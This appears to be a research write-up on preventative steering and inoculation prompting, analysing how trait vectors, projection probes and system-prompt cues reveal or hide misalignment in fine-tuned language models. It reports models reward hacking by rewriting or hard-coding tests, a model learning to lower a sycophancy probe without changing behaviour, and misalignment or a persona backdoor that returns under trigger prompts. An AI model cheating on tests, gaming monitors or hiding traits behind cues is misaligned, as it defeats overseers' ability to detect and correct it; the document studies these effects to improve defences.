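It is uncertain how far the weaker response carries over to ordinary preventative steering. When the vector is present on 5% of the examples, a constant offset would help on those examples but spoil the fit on the other 95%, while becoming less sensitive to the vector would harm the fit much less. When the vector is present on every example, as in Grant and colleagues' runs, an offset doesn't spoil the fit in this way, so those models may keep more of their original response. Dose-response curves for the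 preventatively steered and undefended models would settle this. Until someone measures them, finding that a restored vector has no effect could mean that the weights now ignore it and the trait is still present through some other mechanism.

### Subtracting the vector from a finished model

Subtracting a trait vector at inference does not change the weights, so a low trait score is not evidence of what they contain. It shows that the trait responds to the vector and that suppressing it has side effects.

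The new-facts experiment in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* measures how much each form of steering reduces accuracy on newly taught facts. When steering returned hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 37% with the vector subtracted at inference and 79% with preventative steering. Plain fine-tuning reached 93%. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi tested each fact with a new phrasing of the question, so the model could not succeed by recalling a training conversation word for word.

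The original model answered about 6% of the questions correctly because some events were predictable from earlier ones. Of the 87 percentage points that fine-tuning added, inference-time steering kept 31 (about 36%) and preventative steering kept 73 (about 84%). Inference-time steering also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, while preventative steering preserved it at every coefficient tested.

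These two losses are of different kinds. Steering at inference time doesn't change the weights of the model that scored 93%, so switching the vector off restores that score. The model still has the facts but fails to state them while steered. This makes sense if the hallucination vector carries a general readiness to assert things. The model may be less certain of recently learned facts, so reducing that readiness would suppress them along with the fabrications. The accuracy score can't distinguish caution from confusion if the judge only checks answers against the true fact, because it then marks "I don't know" as wrong.

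The preventatively steered model has different weights, and its 14-point loss in accuracy could have two causes. The model may never have learned those facts, because the vector made them harder to learn. Or it may have learned them with the vector's help and need the vector to state them. Turning the vector back on at evaluation would help distinguish these cases. If accuracy rose toward 93%, the facts were in the weights and the model needed the vector to state them. Hallucination would probably rise too, so this is useful only as a test.

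Subtraction is a blunt tool partly because it moves every token by the same amount, whether or not the trait is present. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compare adding a constant vector with a method called activation capping. If v has length 1 and p is the activation's component along it, capping applies

h' = h − max(0, p − τ)·v

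where τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 3. A token at 5 moves down to 3, and a token at 1 stays where it is. Subtracting 2 from everything would also move the first token to 3, but it would push the second to −1, where ordinary text may never go. A cap might therefore suppress fabrications at a lower cost in facts, provided that fabrications lie further along the vector than true statements do. The new-facts experiment did not test that.

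One can also subtract the vector from a model trained with preventative steering, but compensation is a reason for caution. In the earlier table, the preventatively steered model is at −1.25 with the vector off. Subtracting the vector at c = 2 moves it to −3.25, much further from ordinary activations than either method alone, so a further fall in the trait score could come from damage to the text.

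### Leaving the intervention on

Some methods never remove the intervention. For these, the relevant test is whether the model works with the intervention on, and the score with it off means something different than it does for methods that remove the intervention at deployment.

Adila and colleagues train weights and steering together. Their steering is a small set of learned parameters applied to each layer's output. On its own, it came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% as many parameters. Adila and colleagues expected the combination to do better than either alone because weight changes and steering can express different functions.

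Simply training both at once barely helped. They write a simplified layer as

y'(x) = (I + δh)(x + (W + δW)F(x))

where F(x) is the input to the last matrix of the MLP, δW is the change to that matrix and δh is the learned steering. Let r be the error in the output. At the start of training, under a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes the two parts in proportion to

δW: −r F(x)ᵀ

δh: −r (x + W F(x))ᵀ

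Both parts start with the same error r, so they first correct the output in the same direction. Adila and colleagues measured this overlap in the early updates and found that the two parts were learning the same subspace. They then constrained the two updates to be orthogonal. With this constraint, joint training beat the better of the two single methods by up to 3.8%.

Preventative steering trains only the weights. When the weights and the steering are trained together, each learns part of the task, and without the constraint much of what they learn overlaps. Removing the steering from a jointly trained model would remove part of the solution, so performance should drop. That drop would not be evidence of a hidden trait or a failed defence.

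At the other extreme, a researcher can train the vector and freeze the model. Meek and colleagues do this to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. They gave Qwen3.5-27B tasks with deliberately broken tests that it could pass only by cheating, such as by hard-coding the expected answers. From the transcripts they took 108 passages in which the model commits to cheating, and paired each with six short alternatives in which it chooses an honest solution instead. They then trained the vector to make the honest alternatives more likely and the cheating passages less likely. Each example stops contributing once its loss falls below a target, so that no single example can push the vector so far that the text becomes incoherent.

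Turning steering on at evaluation doesn't change the weights, so the model is exactly the original one when the vector is off, and the train–eval gap is the whole effect of the method.

Meek and colleagues also train separate vectors for addition and capping, and at inference they apply each one using the operation it was trained with. Anyone restoring a vector at evaluation likewise needs to use the same operation, layer and token positions as in training.

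### Reading the three outcomes

Before interpreting any results, researchers should measure the model's loss on its training examples with the vector restored. If the vector is restored correctly, this loss should match the loss recorded at the end of training. If it is much higher, the code is probably at fault.

Restoring the vector also makes the test more like training, which can bring back other things the model learned. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a study of seven inoculation set-ups, found that researchers can misread results about generalisation if they don't control for the shift between training and evaluation, especially when the intervention itself causes that shift. Researchers can check for this by also scoring a harmless habit learned from the same data, such as writing in capitals. If the habit and the trait rise together, the vector may be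 acting as a general cue for behaviour learned in training.

The table lists the main rival explanations for each result, with a check for each.

| Result with the vector restored | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The vector is too weak to produce the trait on these questions | Add it to the starting and undefended models |
| No change | The trait is too rare to measure, even if it returns in full | Look at the undefended model's unsteered score, and use more questions |
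| No change | Fine-tuning rotated the direction | Extract the vector again from the trained model |
| No change | The weights respond less to the vector | Compare dose-response curves across models |
| No change | The weights learned little of the trait, and offset most of the vector | Look for a lower score than the starting model's under the same vector |
| Trait returns | The vector produces the trait in any model | Measure the same rise in the starting model |
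| Trait returns | The vector cancels an offset the weights had learned | See whether the trained and starting models differ by a similar amount with the vector on and off, away from the ends of the scale |
| Trait returns | The weights learned to show the trait when the vector is present | Look for a larger rise than in the starting and undefended models |
| Trait returns | Any disturbance resembling training brings it back | Add a random vector of the same length, and score a harmless habit |
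| Output breaks down | The layer, token positions or scale differ from training | Compare the loss on training examples with the recorded loss |
| Output breaks down | The coefficient is too large for the weights to offset | Check coherence at lower coefficients, and in training runs that used them |
| Output breaks down | The weights handle the vector only on text like the training data | Compare coherence on training prompts and on new questions |

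## Measuring the trait direction after training

A projection probe can test the compensation account more directly than a trait score, because it measures the model's activations along the trait vector rather than the text the model writes. If the weights learned to offset the vector, a preventatively steered model with steering turned off should have a lower projection onto the vector than the starting model, and the undefended model should have a higher one.

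### The projection and how to take it

If h is the activation at one token and v is the trait vector, the projection is

p = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If v is (2, 0) and h is (3, 1), p is 6/2 = 3, which is how far the activation extends in the vector's direction. The probe averages p over the tokens of a response. Dividing p by ‖v‖ once more expresses it in multiples of v, the same units as the steering coefficient.

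The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and responses, with the same system prompt for every model.
2. Run them through the starting model with no steering, and record the activations at one layer, normally the one the vector came from.
3. Do the same with the trained model, again with the vector off.
4. Project the response tokens onto v, average within each response, then average over responses.
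5. Subtract the starting model's average from the trained model's.
6. Repeat the measurement along a random direction and along another trait's vector. If those readings change as much, the shift is not specific to the trait.

The subtraction is necessary because zero has no special meaning on this scale, so only differences between models are meaningful. In the runs by Grant and colleagues, the starting model averages −22.9 along the evil vector, but the negative value doesn't mean that the model is the opposite of evil. Activations at a given layer tend to share a large component, whatever the text. That component cancels out of v but remains in h, and some of it may lie along v. The next layer also rescales each activation before using it.

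### Leaving the vector on by mistake

The commonest mistake is to read the projection at the steered layer while the vector is still on. The activation there is h + c·v, so the probe gives

(h + c·v) · v / ‖v‖ = p + c·‖v‖

The extra c·‖v‖ appears whatever the weights have learned. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the coefficient is 2, so steering adds 20. With invented round numbers, the readings might be:

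| Model | Vector off | Vector on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −23 | −3 |
| Preventatively steered model | −30 | −10 |

The weight changes from training moved the model 7 units away from the trait. Someone who compares the trained model with the vector on (−10) to the starting model with it off (−23) will wrongly conclude that training moved the model 13 units toward the trait.

Comparing within either column gives the correct answer, −7, so on fixed text, turning the vector on adds no information about the weights at that layer. At later layers, the vector's effect depends on the weights. If the models write new answers with the vector on, the text also changes, so the readings can't be compared this simply.

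### A low projection beside a high trait score

Grant and colleagues measured this in the models from their main experiment, which were trained on the most malicious data with a steering coefficient of 2 or a bank of three inoculation prompts. They removed the vector and the prompts, gave every model the same malicious training examples, and read the projection at layer 20. The evil scores in the last column come from the models' own answers to the test questions.

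| Model | Projection, change from starting model | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.0 |
| Preventatively steered | −7.0 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompts | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Undefended | +5.7 | 91.7 |

The signs are what compensation predicts. The undefended model moved toward the trait, and the steered model moved away from it.

The sizes of the shifts roughly fit the one-number model, which predicts that the undefended model moves by 0.75 of the vector and the steered model by −1.25, or 1.67 times as far in the opposite direction. The measured ratio is 1.23, so the weights seem to have offset somewhat less of the vector than predicted. Measuring the vector's length would provide a check on the absolute scale. If the weights had offset the vector completely, the steered and undefended models would be 2‖v‖ apart. They are 12.7 apart, so ‖v‖ would need to be about 6.35.

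On 100 of the training examples, the steered model's projection fell from −22.8 to −30.2 during training and then leveled off, varying by only 0.6 over the second half. The undefended model's projection rose to −16.8. The steered model's leveling off is also consistent with the push away from the trait fading as the weights offset the vector.

But the projections do not match the evil scores. The steered model has a lower projection than the starting model, but it scores 33.3 for evil, while the starting model scores 0.0 and never gave an evil answer in the test. The model trained with inoculation prompts has almost the same evil score as the steered model, but its projection is 9.2 higher. A developer who ranked the four models by projection would wrongly pick the steered one as the safest.

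There are several possible reasons:

- The two measurements use different text. A model could represent someone else's malicious answer as less evil than before and still write malicious answers of its own.
- The projection is an average. The steered model's answers ranged from harmless to vicious, and a shift toward the trait in some contexts could disappear in an average over everything.
- Training may have changed the length of the activations. If every activation became 30% longer without changing direction, a projection of −22.9 would become −29.8, a change almost as large as the one measured. Dividing each projection by the length of its activation would rule this out.
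- The remaining malice may lie along other directions.

The averages alone don't tell us which of these is right.

The probe is more useful for comparing different versions of the same method. Grant and colleagues also projected the activations of models they had steered with the evil and sycophancy vectors at several coefficients, and found that lower projections went with lower trait scores. But a very low projection can also come from a model that no longer writes coherent text. Runs with an earlier version of the evil vector at coefficients of 100, 500 and 1,000 all produced incoherent text, and their projections ended between −556 and −982.

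### Separating the text from the weights

One way to address the mismatch in text is to project each model's own answers onto the trait direction. The projections can then differ both because the trained model writes different text and because it represents the same text differently. A researcher can separate these effects by running the same answers through both models.

Write p(M, T) for the average projection when model M processes text T. Let B be the starting model and F the fine-tuned one, with T_B and T_F the answers each of them wrote. Then

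p(F, T_F) − p(B, T_B) = [p(B, T_F) − p(B, T_B)] + [p(F, T_F) − p(B, T_F)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new text, as the starting model represents it. The second is the effect of the new weights on how the model represents that text. The new weights also cause the first effect, since they produced the text. A judge has access only to the text, so a probe could detect something in the second bracket that a judge cannot.

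Every model in the earlier comparison processed the same training examples, so the −7.0 is entirely an effect of the weights. The steered model's own answers are often malicious, so they would probably raise the projection if the starting model processed them. The combined effect of the text and the weights could therefore be positive or negative. Running the saved answers through both models would show which, without any new training.

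A student did this separation for a university course project in 2026, with sycophancy. It is a small study of one model and one task, but the method is useful. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on two-option science questions in which the user always claims to believe the wrong answer. One reward was for correctness alone. A second also subtracted a judge's rating of how much the response deferred to the user, divided by 100. These are the changes from the starting model on 200 held-out questions:

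| Reward | Judged deference | Sycophancy projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness minus deference, first seed | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Correctness minus deference, second seed | −7.48 | +0.216 |

With the deference penalty, judged deference fell and the projection rose. Separating the effects of the text and the weights suggests that the rise came from the changed answers, rather than from the model becoming more sycophantic internally and learning to hide it from the judge. The trained model's answers from the first seed raised the projection by 0.32 when the starting model processed them and by 0.29 when the trained model did, so the weights contributed only −0.03, which is indistinguishable from noise. Training had produced answers that the judge rated as less deferential but that lay slightly further along the sycophancy vector in either model.

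The judge and the probe may have measured different things. The judge checked for reasoning that accepted the user's belief, while the vector came from prompts that asked for agreement, praise and flattery. The vector passed a steering check, in which adding it at c = 2 raised the sycophancy score from 4 to 90 with coherence at 86. But the shift of 0.29 is only about 0.13 of the standard deviation across the starting model's answers. It also grew with depth over the five layers the student measured, so its size depends on the choice of layer. The write-up gives two accounts of how the student extracted the vector, one using an average over response tokens and the other using the last token.

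This result does not apply to preventative steering. The student rewarded a model for text that a judge approved of, whereas preventative steering trains a model on text that shows the trait while adding a vector to its activations. With preventative steering, measurements on fixed text show that the weights cause a substantial shift.

### How a probe can miss a trait

Suppose a behaviour depends on the sum of two numbers: a, the position along the trait vector v, and b, the position along another direction w at right angles to it. Both start at 0, and the data call for a total of 10. The loss is

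L = (a + b − 10)²

The gradient is the same for a and b, so ordinary training moves each to 5. If something holds a at 0, training moves b to 10.

| Training | Position along v | Position along w | Total | Probe along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Movement along v blocked | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The second model has learned the behaviour in full, but a probe along v reads zero.

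A slightly different version could explain the steered model's negative projection. Suppose fitting the data requires a shift of 5 along v and, separately, 5 along w, perhaps because v carries a cruel tone and w carries harmful advice. If the vector supplies 12 along v during training, the weights learn −7 along v and 5 along w. When a developer removes the vector, the probe reads −7, and the model gives harmful advice in a milder tone. I chose these numbers to match the measured shift, and it is an open question whether malice divides this way.

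Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a trait in more than one way. In one experiment, deleting the gradient along the evil vector hardly reduced what the undefended model learned, although the activations could still move along that vector.

In a more direct example, researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to choose safe options over risky ones in multiple-choice questions. They obtained one steering vector by averaging what a LoRA adapter added to the activations, and another by training a vector directly. Both steered the model toward caution, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5. A probe along one would therefore register a shift of 10 along the other as only about 5. The researchers suggest that many directions may have the same effect.

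They also trained a vector that made the model take risks only when a trigger phrase was present. They added the vector whether or not the phrase was present, so it shifted the activations identically in both cases at the point where it was added. A probe at that point could detect the vector but could not show that the behaviour depended on the phrase.

### How a probe can rise without the trait

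A trait vector can also encode features such as tone or subject matter, so anything that strengthens those features will also raise the projection. For example, an answer that describes a manipulative tactic to warn against it may share vocabulary and subject matter with one that recommends it.

A vector can separate the two sets of answers it came from without tracking the intended trait, so checking for separation isn't enough. The first evil vector for Qwen3-4B passed that check, but a probe along it would have measured refusal rather than evil.

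*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a stronger check. Wu and Tang gave two small models coding problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded their solutions. During reinforcement learning, both models learned to cheat by replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. Wu and Tang extracted a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, and confirmed on another 20 pairs that it separated the two kinds of sentence.

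They then tested how well the projection separated cheating attempts from the rest, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen cheating attempt projects higher than a randomly chosen attempt without cheating (50% is chance). The shortcut direction scored 97.0%, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 51–57%. The controls should have scored higher if the shortcut direction had only been measuring style.

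The shortcut direction tracked cheating more closely than the directions for deception and evaluation awareness did, although both of those seem relevant to cheating. So a direction may not track the behaviour of interest even if it has a sensible name and cleanly separates the example sentences.

Their task made this check easy, because it is obvious whether a program rewrote the tests. For malice or sycophancy, a judge or people have to supply the labels. Before using a probe on a preventatively steered model, someone could collect labelled answers, including harmless ones about unpleasant subjects, and see how well the projection separates them in the starting model.

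### Directions that move during training

A probe may also fail because training has changed which direction carries the trait. Wu and Tang tested this by extracting their three directions again from two trained models, one that had been able to rewrite the tests and one that had not. Every new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its original counterpart.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning need not disturb such directions. But the new directions came from the same general sentences, so the result is weaker evidence about how the models represent cheating in code. Also, nothing in that training pushed against the directions, as preventative steering does. In the preference-training experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, the refusal direction did seem to move.

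To check for this, a researcher can run the original trait and non-trait answers through the trained model with the vector off, and subtract the average activations to get a new vector v′. Reusing the saved answers is better than having the trained model write new ones, because a model that has learned the trait may also show it under the neutral prompt, which would shrink the difference between the two sets.

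The next step is to project both models onto v, and then both onto v′. Projecting each model onto its own vector can produce a large false shift, because activations are long compared with the changes under study. For an activation of length ‖h‖, changing the vector can change the reading by as much as

‖h‖ · √(2 − 2cos(v, v′))

For a cosine of 0.99 and an activation of length 100 (an invented figure), the result is about 14, twice the shift that Grant and colleagues measured in the steered model.

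If the trained model scores lower than the starting model along v but higher along v′, the measurement along v is falsely reassuring. If the trait remains even though the trained model scores lower along both, rotation is a less likely explanation, but the model could still represent the trait along a direction that neither vector captures.

### Reading a trait from activation differences

These probes all need a direction chosen in advance. One can instead subtract the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and examine the direction of the difference.

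Researchers measured the trait direction in Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning an adapter on a single MLP, using questions about risk, to make the model prefer safe options. They ran a Wikipedia passage about poetry, about 90 tokens long, through the original and fine-tuned models. The difference in the MLP's output pointed in nearly the same direction at every token except the first. They averaged 20 of these differences and compared the result with the directions the model uses to predict each word. Among the closest were "cautious", "limiting" and "reduction", and among the furthest were "thrilling" and "thrill". The effect of the training was therefore visible even in text unrelated to risk.

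This case was unusually simple because the adapter acted at only one place in the model and added nearly the same vector whatever the text. An adapter spread over all layers may produce differences that vary more with the text.

The same method could test for a second route in a preventatively steered model. Let d be the average difference between the trained and starting models' activations on ordinary text. Compensation predicts that d has a negative component along v. Removing that component leaves

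r = d − ((d · v) / ‖v‖²) v

which contains whatever else training changed on average. A researcher could add r to the starting model's activations and score its answers. If the model becomes malicious, training has taught it some of the trait in a direction that the original probe cannot detect.

An average difference in activations still leaves out a lot about how an intervention works. Grant and colleagues measured the average shift in activations that their inoculation prompts cause, and found that it had a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the evil vector at layer 20. They then trained a model with these average shifts added at all layers, in place of the prompts. This model had an evil score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the model trained with the prompts, so the shifts worked as a defence.

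But before training, the gradients under the two defences were not very similar (average cosine 0.428). The gradient under the prompts was closer to the gradient with no defence (0.665). Part of the mismatch may come from adding the shifts at every layer, which compounds them. Still, two interventions can have related effects on the average activation but produce quite different gradients.

### Putting the projection in the reward

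If a probe tracked a trait reliably, a developer might want to train against it. The student tried this in a third run by subtracting both the deference rating and the sycophancy projection from the reward. The projection was measured in standard deviations from the starting model's mean.

The projection fell by 2.76, or about 1.2 standard deviations. Judged deference fell by only 1.69 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and accuracy barely changed. The model had learned to lower the projection without clearly changing the behaviour it was meant to measure.

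The reward helps explain this, because it capped the deference penalty at 1 but put no limit on the projection term. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the deference rating from 100 to 0. The student tried only one weighting and one seed, so a smaller weight on the projection might have worked better.

When the starting model processed the new answers, the projection was 2.01 lower than before, so the change in text accounted for about 73% of the drop. The change in weights accounted for the remaining 0.75. The weights' contribution is odd because the student had computed the projection during training with the adapter switched off. The reward therefore depended only on the text and did not directly encourage the model to represent that text differently. The change in representation may have been a by-product of learning to write the new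 answers.

Wu and Tang designed their penalty with this kind of gaming in mind. One version changes the reward r to

r′ = r − α · max(z, 0)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and z is how far an attempt's shortcut score lies above the average for its group, in standard deviations. An attempt below the average gets no bonus, so the model gains nothing directly by pushing its score ever lower. The student's reward had no such limit. Wu and Tang report that penalising the score during training suppressed cheating more robustly than steering the model away from the shortcut direction as it generated answers. However, the group average moves as the model changes, so some pressure to lower the score remains even after cheating has become rare. A fixed threshold would avoid that.

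Preventative steering has no projection term in its loss, but it can still directly lower the projection onto the training vector, because the weights may learn to offset that vector. A lower projection would then be weak evidence that the trait has gone. A better test would use a vector extracted from different questions and prompts, ideally by someone who had no part in choosing the training vector.

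### What needs a causal test

A probe alone can determine whether a model's activations on a given set of texts moved along v, and whether they moved more along v than along control directions. Running the same answers through both models can also show how much of a shift comes from the text and how much from the weights. A probe can't establish that the trait is absent, or that the shift caused a change in behaviour.

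Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing what the model does. Restoring the training vector is one test, but the projections allow a more precise one. The steered and undefended models differ by 12.7 along the evil vector. A researcher could add that amount to the steered model's activations at layer 20, so that its average position matches the undefended model's, and then score its answers.

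If the evil score rises from 33.3 to around 91.7, the position along the vector is enough to explain the difference between the two models. If it rises only to 60, some of the protection comes from something other than that position. The reverse test is to subtract 12.7 along the vector from the undefended model's activations and check whether its score falls to about 33.

The model trained with inoculation prompts has nearly the same evil score as the steered model, although its projection onto the vector is 9.2 higher. Lowering that projection by 9.2 should make the model much less evil if projection has the same effect in both models. If its score hardly changes, equal projections can't be interpreted the same way in the two models.

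The figures of 12.7 and 9.2 come from the malicious training examples, so the researcher would need to remeasure them on the test questions before using them. Each test also needs the usual random-vector control and coherence score.

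## Suppressed trait or trait tied to a cue

A low trait score with the vector off can mean that training taught the model little of the trait. It can also mean that the model learned the trait but tied it to a cue that was present in training and is missing from the test. The cue could be the steering vector, an inoculation prompt, the system prompt or the format of the training data. Anything that resembles the cue closely enough might bring the trait back.

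### Why an ordinary test can't separate them

In preventative steering the vector is usually on for every training example, so the loss never depends on what the model does without it. A variant of the earlier log-odds equation shows the consequence:

log-odds of the trait = b + (e + k)·z

Here z is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the model's tendency to show the trait without the cue. The cue raises the trait by e in any model, including the starting one, and k is an extra response to the cue learned in training. Because z is always 1 in training, fitting the data determines only the sum b + e + k. A test without the cue measures only b.

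Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model sits at −6 (the trait appears in about 0.2% of answers) and the data call for +2 (about 88%):

| What training did | b | e | k | Trained model, no cue | Trained model, cue | Starting model, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the cue and taught the trait | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Taught nothing, because the cue supplied the trait | −6 | 8 | 0 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
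| Tied the trait to a meaningless cue | −6 | 0 | 8 | −6 | 2 | −6 |
| Taught an offset, because the cue supplied too much | −10 | 12 | 0 | −10 | 2 | 6 |

A model that learned nothing and a model that tied the trait to a cue both score −6 without the cue and 2 with it. Distinguishing them requires the starting model's score with the same cue.

All four rows fit the training data equally well, so the loss doesn't favour any of them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* makes a similar point about prompts. Standard inoculation puts the same prompt on every response, so the model has to infer where the trait should stop.

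If a developer steers only on the bad examples, the vector predicts which examples show the trait, and a model fits the data best by showing the trait only when the vector is on. A developer might steer selectively to protect what the model learns from the clean examples, but doing so encourages the model to treat the vector as a cue.

### Controls with the wrong vector

Not every constant cue seems able to hide a trait, because a random vector protects a model much less than the evil vector does. In the runs by Grant and colleagues, which used vectors of the same length, models trained with a random vector kept 98% of the undefended model's evil score, and those trained with a sycophancy vector kept 95%. The random vector disturbed the model's predictions about as much as the evil vector did, so it didn't fail because it was too weak.

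They ran the same control on inoculation prompts, using one fixed prompt per run. The evil score stayed at 97% of its undefended level with random sentences and 95% with neutral instructions. With prompts that asked for sycophancy, it averaged 66% of that level, but individual scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0, so testing only one off-trait prompt could have supported almost any conclusion.

These controls count against a pure cue account, in which the content of the cue doesn't matter, but they don't rule out a cue that works because of its content. The evil vector already pushes the model toward malice, and the model may learn to strengthen that response more easily than it could learn a new malicious response to a random vector.

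The large drop that steering caused in already evil models is separate evidence against hiding. Tying new learning to a cue wouldn't remove a trait the model already showed without the cue, but an offset would.

The evidence is less clear for harmless habits. Grant and colleagues trained on malicious answers written in capital letters. When they used a single prompt that asked only for capitals, 18% of the evil expression remained. They note that an associative account predicts this pattern, in which a prompt that explains part of what the model would learn from the data keeps it from learning most of the rest. When they drew from three capitals prompts instead, 80% remained. With neutral prompts or random facts, at least 92% remained, whichever recipe they used.

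Strong steering has a similar side effect. The evil vector at c = 9 blocked most of the capitals. The model may have failed to learn to write in capitals, or it may have tied the habit to the vector. Adding the vector back and counting capital letters would help show which happened. If the starting model doesn't write in capitals under the vector, e is zero for this habit, and any return of the capitals must come from something the model learned.

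### Changing the system prompt

Context did matter in another of their tests. Grant and colleagues trained all these models with one short system prompt and then tested them with Qwen's default one. The steered model's large drop came up earlier, and the other models help to interpret it:

| Training on the malicious data | Evil score, training system prompt | Evil score, default system prompt | Change |
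|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | 85.0 | −6.7 |
| Random vector | about 90 | about 85 | −5.3 |
| Evil vector, c = 2 | 33.3 | 4.8 | −28.5 |
| Three inoculation prompts | 31.6 | 1.2 | −30.4 |
| Sycophancy prompts, average | about 60 | about 9 | −51.1 |

Most of the evil behaviour that remained with either defence therefore depended on the training system prompt. The undefended model could have used that prompt as a cue too, but it became evil under both prompts. Adding a vector in training doesn't create the dependence by itself, since the random-vector model behaved like the undefended one.

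Part of the contrast comes from the scale, because scores in the middle move more easily than scores near the top. Treating the scores as probabilities gives a rough correction. The undefended model's fall from 91.7 to 85.0 is a drop of 0.67 in log-odds. The same drop would take the steered model from 33.3 to about 20, but it fell to 4.8. So the steered model seems to depend more on context than the undefended model does.

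This result concerns the 33 points of evil that survived the defence, and is only weak evidence about the 58 points that steering prevented. Those could still be absent, offset or tied to the vector. The comparison also uses only one alternative prompt, Qwen's default, which may bring out the original assistant's behaviour more strongly than an unfamiliar prompt would. Testing several unrelated prompts would show whether leaving the training context is enough to make the trait disappear.

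### Context cues as a confound

The same problem affects research on inoculation prompting. The study of seven inoculation set-ups mentioned earlier included training runs with prompts unrelated to the data, such as a plain fact. Removing these prompts at test time weakened some of the learned traits in five of the set-ups, strongly in one and moderately in four. In a sixth, which taught models to write in Spanish and in capital letters, the unrelated prompts made the traits generalise better. The results for the seventh were inconclusive.

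The researchers also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. If the fixed wording had been acting as a cue, rephrasing should bring back any trait the model had tied to it. In one set-up, the wanted trait recovered while the unwanted one stayed low, but in most of the others the unwanted trait came back too.

They conclude that context cues explain part of inoculation's effect in some set-ups, but they couldn't measure how much. Rephrasing may also weaken the inoculation itself, and each data point comes from a single training run. In two of the set-ups, training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce broad misalignment considerably, much as in the experiment by Grant and colleagues.

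They also found that an inoculation prompt can produce a misleadingly good score by preventing learning of every kind. Some prompts instruct the model to do exactly what the training data show, so the model already fits the data and has little left to learn. A low score for the unwanted trait then doesn't show whether the method is selective.

The choice of test prompt can also create a false success. In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data in which half the answers were malicious. One run used an irrelevant prompt for the malicious half and the model's default system prompt for the clean half. The irrelevant prompt seemed protective when the model was tested with its default prompt, but the protection weakened under a different neutral prompt. A prompt describing the malice protected the model under both test prompts. The default prompt had probably become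 a cue for clean behaviour. Steering only the malicious examples would create the same false success, because the absence of the vector would become the cue.

Cues can also come from the training data, without a protective prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. A system prompt that imitated the format of the code data raised the misaligned share to 25.0%.

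They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a malicious inoculation prompt, using eight seeds. Several entirely benign system prompts made these models misaligned, including some that asked for honesty. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code, so simple obedience to the prompts can't explain the result.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to claim to be Hitler when a question contained a particular formatting instruction. Models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%. An instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. When the inoculation prompt used in training was worded differently, however, the persona returned only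 under very similar prompts. The researchers present the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

### A study of hidden misalignment

In August 2026, a forum study argued that inoculation hides misalignment instead of preventing it. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice and varied only the system prompt used in training. These are the rates of misaligned answers to 41 questions unrelated to medicine, with the training prompt removed:

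| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad advice, no added prompt | 37.4% |
| Bad advice, malicious prompt | 3.6% |
| Bad advice, one of three neutral facts | 14.3% |
| Bad advice, 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt | 16.7% |
| Correct medical advice | 4.0% |
| No fine-tuning | 3.7% |

The neutral facts gave real protection here but almost none in the runs by Grant and colleagues. Broad misalignment is a by-product of training on medical advice, whereas the malicious data directly show the trait that the test measures. This may explain the difference, since a by-product may be easier to confine to the training context.

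The researcher had pre-registered a comparison in which each model answered eight questions with its training prompt restored, with 200 samples per question for each of five seeds. The untouched model answered under the same prompts:

| Prompt used in training and restored | Trained model | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral facts | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The malicious prompt made the untouched model misbehave slightly more often than the trained model in the first row, so a learned cue isn't needed to explain that model's rise. The model in the second row, trained with neutral facts, did learn a cue. Without the second column, both trained models would seem to have hidden misalignment. In the notation above, e accounts for the first row and k for the second.

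The argument that even the malicious prompt only hides misalignment depends on measurements of the models' activations. The researcher subtracted the untouched model's average activation at layer 24 from the undefended model's and used the difference as a "misalignment direction". Removing this direction from the undefended model's activations cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction cut them only to 21.1%.

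A second pre-registered analysis compared the inoculated models along this direction with no prompt present. After accounting for how much each prompt had suppressed the behaviour, the prompt's meaning had no detectable effect (estimate −0.007, 95% interval −0.052 to 0.039).

The most striking internal result came from an analysis the researcher added after seeing the data. On a scale where 0 is the undefended model and 1 is the model trained on correct advice, the three inoculated models scored between 1.3 and 1.8 with no prompt. With their training prompts restored, they scored between 0.50 and 0.53.

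This suggests that some of the internal change depends on the prompt, but it is far from showing that the models became as misaligned as usual. The direction also reflects medical training in general, since the model trained on correct advice behaved well but still lay 61% of the way from the untouched model to the misaligned one. The return is smaller when the untouched model is used as the reference instead. The malicious-prompt model then moves from 0.71 to 0.36, and the neutral-fact model only from 0.59 to 0.45.

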